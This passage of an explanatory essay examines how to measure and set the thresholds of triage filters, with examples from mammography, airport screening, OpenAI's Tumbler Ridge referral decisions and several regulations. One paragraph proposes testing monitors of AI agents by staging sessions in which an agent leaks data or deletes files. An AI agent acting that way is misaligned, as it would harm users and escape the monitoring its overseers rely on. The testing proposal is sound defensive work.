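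These results apply to any triage filter that passes items to a human reviewer. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a keyword search has a recall of 70%, ranking software 80% and human reviewers 75%, 42% of the relevant documents get through all three. A company that samples only what its software discarded would report 80% recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an adviser to plaintiffs, describes recent US cases in which judges rejected tests of the unread documents alone and required samples of the accepted, rejected and unread documents.

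Outsiders can't always get the results. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes a ruling that LinkedIn did not have to disclose its elusion estimates, partly because it had already disclosed what the agreed protocol required. DLA Piper (2026) takes the decision to mean that a party must first show a specific deficiency in the documents it received. That is difficult without the estimates, because the party can't see which documents were left out.

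### Planting known cases

An auditor who plants important items knows how many there are without searching for them. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener notices and gives the screener feedback. Screeners also see threats more often, which should reduce the prevalence effect described earlier. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

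*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of bags. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% and 90%. Airports see too few real bombs to measure this rate from them.

But the projected images don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After adjusting for the extra misses they had deliberately included, they found that 34% showed either a visible fault, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

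Screeners who recognise a fake by its faults will score better than they would against real threats. This could have raised the 88% only to a limited extent, because even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the rest. The error from threats that the library's designers did not foresee has no such limit. A terrorist may hide a bomb in a way that is not in the library, and the hit rate on projected images doesn't measure how often screeners would find it.

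Where the auditor inserts the case also determines what the audit tests. A projected threat tests the screener but not the X-ray machine, because the software adds the threat after the machine has produced its image. Anthropic's swapped permission prompt similarly tested the people who approved commands. To test an email filter and its user together, the auditor would have to send the planted message from outside.

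Planting messages can save a lot of reading. With 400 planted messages, a tester could measure a recall of 80% to within about four percentage points. To find 400 naturally occurring important messages in the stream of 10,000 a day, someone would have to read all 200,000 messages that arrive over 20 days.

### The MASAI trial

Breast-cancer screening programmes can find misses without relying on samples or invented cases. If a mammogram misses a cancer, the woman may develop symptoms before her next appointment, and her doctors will diagnose it whatever the screening programme decided. Researchers call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer.

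Gommers, Hernström and colleagues used this to compare two ways of reading mammograms in the Swedish MASAI trial (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

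About 90% of the AI group's mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which agrees with the 44.2% drop in reading workload that Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. The full counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

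| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups, at roughly 1.5%.

The number of interval cancers bears most directly on misses. A rise in cancers found at screening is good news only if those cancers would have caused harm, and it doesn't show how many others the radiologists overlooked. Verification bias affects this trial too, although it is one of the best available. The share of cancers found at screening is less reliable than it looks because its denominator includes only cancers that somebody found. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have started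 with about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 65 fewer in the standard group. If the standard group also had 420 cancers, double reading caught 62% of them, not 73.8%.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years if screening had missed them. The other 65 might have surfaced later or might never have caused symptoms. Some of the difference could also be chance. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

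ecancer reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial doesn't establish this. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be chance. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The result just meets that standard.

An interval cancer isn't always a miss, either. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland. Only 31% showed visible signs of cancer. If the same was true in Sweden, about 29 of the standard group's 93 interval cancers were visible misses. The trial can't rule out an 18% increase in interval cancers, or about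 17 more. If all of those were visible misses, AI-supported reading would have led to nearly 60% more of them. The point estimate suggests there were fewer, but even a trial of 100,000 women provides only a few dozen misses to compare.

The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks on the images. Sending 90% of mammograms to one radiologist may have caused some misses, which the marks more than made up for. A hospital that adopted the triage without the marks could get worse results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. It also used version 1.7 of the AI, and there is already a version 2.1.

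Researchers can combine a trial with a search of what the filter discarded. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, in which an AI scored mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. Women with scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial, which randomly offered some of them an MRI scan. This reserves an expensive second test for the women most likely to have a missed cancer. Like sampling the highest-scoring documents, it can't find misses that scored low. When researchers applied MASAI's AI to past mammograms in Norway, only about 45% of interval cancers had the top score, so rechecking that group could not have found the rest.

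### Which method suits inboxes, digests and AI monitors

| Method | Main cost | Time to a result | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling discards | Reading, which grows as misses become rarer | Days or weeks | Roughly how many real items the filter missed, if the reader recognises them |
| Planting known cases | Making realistic cases | Hours or days | How often the filter or reviewer catches cases of that kind |
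| Randomised trial | Many participants and a reliable record of harm | Nearly five years for MASAI | Whether one system leads to more harm than another |

Planting messages would be a good first test of an inbox assistant. A tester could send volunteers messages about a changed appointment or an unpaid bill from unfamiliar addresses, and count how many the assistant showed them. The result would apply to first messages from a hospital or court but not to mail from colleagues, because assistants favour familiar senders. Users could supplement this test by reading a sample of their own discarded messages, which would avoid showing their mail to strangers. But to estimate the number of misses under setting B to within a quarter, a company would need to find about 60 of them, which means reading about 150,000 discarded messages.

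A company with billions of users could also run a trial that randomly gives some volunteers the AI inbox and others the ordinary one. With permission, it could then ask their banks or clinics about late payments and missed appointments. Like interval cancers, these records don't depend on what the filter flagged. If 1% of people paid a bill late each month, the trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect a rise to 1.1%, and it could finish in months.

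The list of needed stories suggested earlier can test what a news digest misses using real events, whereas planting invented stories would mislead readers. Official medicine recalls and flood warnings could supply part of that list. Sampling the omitted stories takes little work, because a digest may leave out only a few dozen a night. A trial would be hard to run because missing a news story rarely leaves a record of harm.

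Planted cases are the most practical way to count what a monitor of AI agents misses. A company can stage sessions in which an agent leaks data or deletes files on a disposable computer, and mix their records with ordinary ones. People who did not build the monitor should write the cases, and others should try to tell them from real sessions, much as Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to judge the X-rays. Random sampling is a poor way to count rare misbehaviour, but it can turn up kinds that nobody thought to stage.

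A trial could assign sessions at random to two monitors and count the incidents that customers later reported or that showed up in system logs. If one session in 100,000 led to such an incident, detecting a 50% drop in that rate would take nearly five million sessions per group, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of records. The trial would count only harm that somebody noticed, as did the staff reports that OpenAI compared with its monitor's alerts. Customers would soon complain about a deleted database but might not notice a stolen password, so the company would still need to plant thefts to learn how often its monitor misses them.

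## Who sets the threshold: laws, contracts, defaults and disputes

A company can use planted cases to find out how many thefts its monitor misses at each threshold, but somebody still has to decide how many misses are acceptable. That decision is simplest when the person making it bears both kinds of error. Someone who adjusts the spam filter on a private account loses a few seconds whenever spam gets through and occasionally loses a wanted message, and can choose which error to reduce at the expense of the other. More often, one party chooses the threshold and somebody else bears at least one kind of error.

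### The developer: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

Developers mostly set thresholds through defaults, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode standard in Claude Code and Meta did when it raised its removal thresholds. OpenAI's system for detecting violent plans in ChatGPT has no user setting, since anyone planning an attack would turn detection off.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation, and trained reviewers then read it in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Each step has its own threshold, and a case must pass all of them before it reaches the police.

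In June 2025, a user's account met OpenAI's threshold for a ban but not its threshold for telling the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes a lawsuit which says that the company's software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting banned users missed.

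On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two were relatives at home, and the others were an educator and five children at the local secondary school, where the user then died by suicide. The Government of British Columbia says another 27 people were wounded.

In her February 26 letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reassessment of the automated systems' thresholds.

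That last promise is sensible, but it addresses a step that had worked, since the software did flag the account. The timing of the new criteria is more troubling. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago", so they may have been in force before the shooting. If so, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have led to a referral in time, but O'Leary mentioned no such review in the letter.

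### What the lawsuits dispute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised publicly in April (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Families of seven victims sued that month. On September 2, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in a federal court in San Francisco.

The new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations factors played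 any part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended alerting the police.

British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. It wants damages to help pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province also alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety staff.

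The two versions imply different remedies. If reviewers followed a standard that was too strict, OpenAI was right to loosen it. If investigators wanted to call the police and executives stopped them, the standard may have been good enough, and looser criteria won't help unless investigators have the final say. The conversations would show how alarming the account looked in June 2025, but the province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

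No court has yet decided between the two versions. OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also argues that the cases belong in Canada because the police, mental health providers and school officials who could explain what led to the attack are there (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The legal commentator kylaleelawyer says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles (*British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*).

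### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. The referrals averaged a little over two a day. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users. If there were 500 million, OpenAI referred about one user in 2.5 million during the quarter.

The number of referrals could be far too low or far too high. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no figure for any earlier quarter. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals. OpenAI also didn't report how many conversations its software flagged, how many users it banned without a referral, or what the police found.

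OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is about 300 times as many per quarter as its referrals for violence. Some difference is to be expected, because software can match known abuse images automatically, while assessing a threat takes judgement. But US law also penalises companies that fail to report abuse material they know about, and there is no similar federal duty to report a user who may be planning a shooting.

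To support its claim about disrupted plots, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of them, in which a farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators may have lacked something they needed to judge how serious he was.

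The case also shows why the precision of referrals is hard to measure. A nurse who answers an alarm can usually tell from the patient's condition whether it was false, but when police arrest someone who has not yet attacked anybody, there may be no way to tell whether they prevented a murder or acted on a false alarm.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. As Rijo notes, it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts.

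### Privacy and over-reporting

Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that when OpenAI first disclosed that it might report users to the police, many people were angry that it was scanning their conversations at all. People tell ChatGPT about violent fantasies, frightening relatives and plots for novels. A lower threshold would send more of these conversations to human reviewers and then to the police, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

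OpenAI has put privacy ahead of catching every danger. It explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private. It has since developed gentler responses. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may be notified of signs of acute distress, and in April OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

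These alternatives help because mistakenly messaging a friend does much less harm than mistakenly sending the police. By the earlier threshold rule, OpenAI should notify a trusted contact at a lower probability of harm than it would need to call the police. A similar argument applies to letting ChatGPT end a conversation that dwells on hurting somebody, which OpenAI announced in October, because the user can start another chat if the software was wrong. But none of these steps protects a potential victim as well as a police investigation might, and a friend may not know what to do with the warning.

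Reporting can also discourage people from talking. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. Other states later adopted similar duties at different times. Griffin Edwards compared them in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that mandatory duties to warn were followed by about 5% more homicides. Perhaps patients stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so this is far from proof that the laws caused the increase, and the finding may not apply to chatbots. But a user who fears being reported can easily switch to a model that runs on a home computer, where nobody will flag the conversation.

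### What one visible miss can show

Any threshold that spares most innocent users will sometimes miss a guilty one, so one miss doesn't show the threshold was wrong. To judge that, we would need to know how many other accounts looked the same to the reviewers.

Suppose reviewers see 1,000 such accounts a year and one of the users goes on to attack people. If a referral always prevented the attack, OpenAI should refer all 1,000 as long as one attack is worse than 999 needless referrals. Most people would probably agree that a mass shooting is. If there were 100,000 such accounts, the same policy would send the police after 99,999 people who were not going to attack anyone, and officers would struggle to investigate them all properly. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number needed to judge which case is closer to the truth.

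A referral also doesn't always prevent an attack. If the police could stop only one in four attacks after a referral, an attack would have to be about 4,000 times as bad as a needless referral to justify referring the 1,000. OpenAI's argument that much of the evidence about causes is in Canada is partly about whether a referral would have worked, since a court would have to decide what the police would have done with a warning eight months before the shooting.

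The public also sees a lopsided sample of cases. This user's case was widely reported, but almost nobody hears about users who never hurt anyone after OpenAI banned them without referring them to the police. People whom the police question after a mistaken referral have good reasons to keep quiet about it. A company that adjusts its threshold after each notorious case will therefore tend to set it too low. Ordinary users of an email filter tend to make the opposite mistake, because they notice only false alarms.

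A single miss can still show how a system fails. OpenAI's own explanation suggests that the criteria depended too much on users describing their plans in detail, which many attackers won't do. The second account revealed a separate weakness that no change to the referral threshold could fix. Both problems were worth acting on, even though we can't tell from this case how often either occurs.

For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that OpenAI would refer the account today. Anyone who knows how a case ended can write criteria that would have caught it. OpenAI could test its criteria by showing reviewers old conversations from less famous attackers, mixed with several hundred from people who harmed nobody, and counting how many from each group they would refer.

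### The buyer: weapons scanners in schools

Some developers let the organisation that buys the system choose the threshold. Evolv, a US company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from everyday metal objects. Customers can choose among several sensitivity settings. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife through one of the scanners at a high school in Utica, New York, and stabbed another student. The BBC reported in 2023 that the district had spent about $3.7 million on the scanners. The district replaced the scanner at that school with metal detectors.

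A school can't simply choose the most sensitive setting, because a knife contains about as much metal as many harmless objects. Suppose 1,000 students arrive within half an hour and four guards can each search one bag a minute. They can search 120 bags in that time, so they keep up only if the scanner flags at most 12% of students. At a setting that flags 30%, the last student would get in 45 minutes late. Guards under that pressure might start waving people through, which would bring back the misses the setting was meant to prevent.

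Students bear both errors here, because a missed knife could injure them and a false alarm leads guards to search them. The administrators who choose the setting hear about long queues every morning but may never have to deal with a stabbing.

The manufacturer's claims also influence the choice of sensitivity. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items. The settlement barred Evolv from making such claims without evidence and let some schools cancel their contracts. It did not set a detection rate or specify which sensitivity schools should use.

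A contract could do more by requiring the seller to state, for the exact setting the school will use, what share of particular guns and knives the scanner detects and what share of ordinary students it flags. Otherwise, the seller can quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a less sensitive one, and no customer will get both.

Even then, the customer would need to test for misses. New York City tried Evolv scanners in subway stations in 2024. The scanners checked 2,749 people, raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, so about 9% of the flags were for weapons. The trial could not measure the share of weapons the scanners missed, because nobody searched the people they let through.

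### The individual user: a dial for comments

In 2019 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Tune, an experimental browser extension that let people set their own threshold for online comments. A dial like a volume control determined how toxic a comment had to be before the extension hid it. The settings ranged from hiding all comments to showing all of them.

This suits a personal setting because users bear most of the harm from both errors. They miss worthwhile comments if they set the dial too low and read abuse if they set it too high. When a comment is wrongly hidden, its author loses one reader, whereas if the platform removed it, the author would lose the entire audience.

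The same freedom is harder to defend when the filter protects other people. A programmer who lets an AI agent run any command on an employer's server avoids interruptions, but the employer's customers may lose their data. OpenAI's notifications for parents and trusted contacts are a compromise in which the user can choose who receives a warning, but OpenAI decides what triggers it.

### Regulators: radiology software in the United States

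In 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, software from Viz.ai that looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. In a test on 300 scans, it flagged 87.8% of those with a blockage and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the rest. If one scan in ten showed a blockage, about half of the software's alerts would be correct. The FDA also created a category for similar triage products and set rules that later ones must follow.

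Those rules require a manufacturer to show that its product provides effective triage, but they don't specify a recall or a false-alarm rate. Manufacturers have often tested against a goal of 80% for both recall and specificity, the share of unimportant cases left unflagged. A product that barely met both goals would have a precision of about 7.5% if 2% of scans mattered. The goals set minimums for recall and specificity but still allow a wide choice of thresholds.

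The FDA's most important decision was that products in this category may not remove unflagged scans from the queue, and doctors must continue to read every scan as they normally would. A patient whose condition the software misses therefore loses the chance of a faster diagnosis but should still be diagnosed. Returning blocked mail to the sender instead of deleting it similarly limits the harm when a spam filter blocks legitimate mail.

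This protection is weaker when the hospital is busy. Each flagged scan that moves up the queue makes the others wait longer, so a patient whose blockage the software missed could wait longer than before the hospital bought the software. A doctor may also read an unflagged scan less carefully. The FDA's approach limits the harm from a miss, but the hospital still has to employ enough people to read every scan in the queue.

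### Regulators: two European laws

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other internet services to report regularly on their content moderation. Those that use automated moderation must include indicators of the software's accuracy and its possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language, which could reveal, for example, that a filter works well in German but badly in Maltese. The Act also bars platforms from using automation alone to decide users' complaints about moderation.

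None of this sets a balance between misses and false alarms. The Act itself doesn't define the error rate, so a platform might publish the share of its removals that were mistaken without estimating how much harmful content it missed. Two platforms could report the same error rate but have measured different things.

The Act has a rule resembling a referral threshold. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, and the crime need only be likely to take place. That seems to be a lower bar than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for in June 2025. The rule covers a chatbot's conversations only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is open to dispute. The Act also forbids any general duty to monitor users, so a company that doesn't monitor them has little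 to report, as with the US law on child abuse reports.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that prioritises emergency calls or patients in emergency care, but not an ordinary email assistant or news digest. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

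The word "appropriate" lets the provider decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. If few calls to an emergency line are life-threatening, even a filter that flagged no calls would have high accuracy. The Act doesn't explicitly require the provider to state the false-alarm rate or the recall, which is the share of life-threatening calls the filter catches.

Providers must also design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time, but the Act sets no limit on how many flags one person may have to review.

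The Act comes closest to fixing a balance between misses and false alarms in its rule on identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If two reviewers each accepted 21% of false matches, as in Edakoth and colleagues' hardest range, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 4%. But if each also rejected a third of the true matches, as those volunteers did, 56% of true matches would be rejected by at least one of them. Lawmakers evidently considered it much worse to stop an innocent person than to miss a wanted one, though the Act sets a procedure rather than a number.

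### Courts: the spam filter that cost an appeal

Courts judge a threshold after it has harmed someone. In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe* (2017), a Florida appeal court considered a law firm whose email system permanently deleted suspected spam without any notification. In March 2014 a trial court emailed the firm an order to pay the other side's legal fees. The firm's lawyers never saw it, and their client missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

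They asked the trial court to reopen the matter so they could appeal, arguing that the mistake was excusable. The court refused, and the appeal court agreed. A computer consultant had warned the firm that its settings could delete legitimate mail, but the firm had rejected a safer arrangement to save money. The other side's lawyers had an employee check the court's online records every three weeks. The firm would have found the order in time if it had done the same.

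The judges didn't need to know the filter's recall. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, US courts sometimes find someone careless for skipping a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This test is nearly the same as the earlier threshold rule. The Florida court applied a different legal standard, but the comparison still clearly favored checking, since a few minutes of it would have protected a client's right to appeal.

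The firm had saved the money, but its client, a public utility, lost the appeal. The utility might recover some of the loss by suing the firm, but the people who pay its water bills had no say in how its lawyers filtered their email. Liability can correct this imbalance if firms expect to pay for their misses, and it works best when the missed item left a record and the precaution was cheap.

Both conditions are harder to meet in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The precaution is a policy of making a phone call about every similar account, but the court will see only one of those accounts. If a jury considers only the burden of that one call, the precaution will seem to require almost no effort. Large damages could then lead AI companies to refer almost anyone who mentions a gun, as Takáts's model predicts for banks that face heavy fines. If the suits fail for reasons such as where the families filed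 them, companies will learn little about what the law requires.

### Arguments over who should decide

The case for letting users set the threshold is strongest where people differ and their choices mostly affect themselves. For example, personal thresholds reduced errors in Gmail's Priority Inbox, and no expert could have chosen a single threshold that suited everyone as well. The best objection is that users rarely notice misses, so adjusting a filter whenever it annoys them will gradually make it miss more.

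Experts can measure both errors, estimate base rates, work out how many flags a team can handle and think about rare disasters before they happen. But an expert who knows the probability that a user will attack someone can't work out from that alone how many innocent people the police should question to prevent it. That is a judgement about other people's safety and privacy, and an expert who works for the company may not be free to make it. In the Tumbler Ridge dispute, the families say that OpenAI's executives ignored the experts, while Kwon describes professionals doing incredibly difficult work. If Kwon is right, experts applied a standard that their own company now considers too strict.

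Public disclosure would let people outside the company check such judgements. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are the ones who make money from them. After the shooting, Canada's justice minister warned that new rules could follow if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*.

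Companies object that publishing their thresholds would help people evade them. That is a good reason to keep the exact signals secret, but an attacker learns almost nothing from the number of users a company banned last year or the share of referrals that police found useful. A more serious problem is that companies can improve a published number without improving their decisions. If newspapers treat more referrals as a sign of diligence, OpenAI could double its total by referring people it now considers harmless. It would be harder to look good this way if the company also had to publish what an independent reviewer found in a random sample of the cases it chose not to refer.
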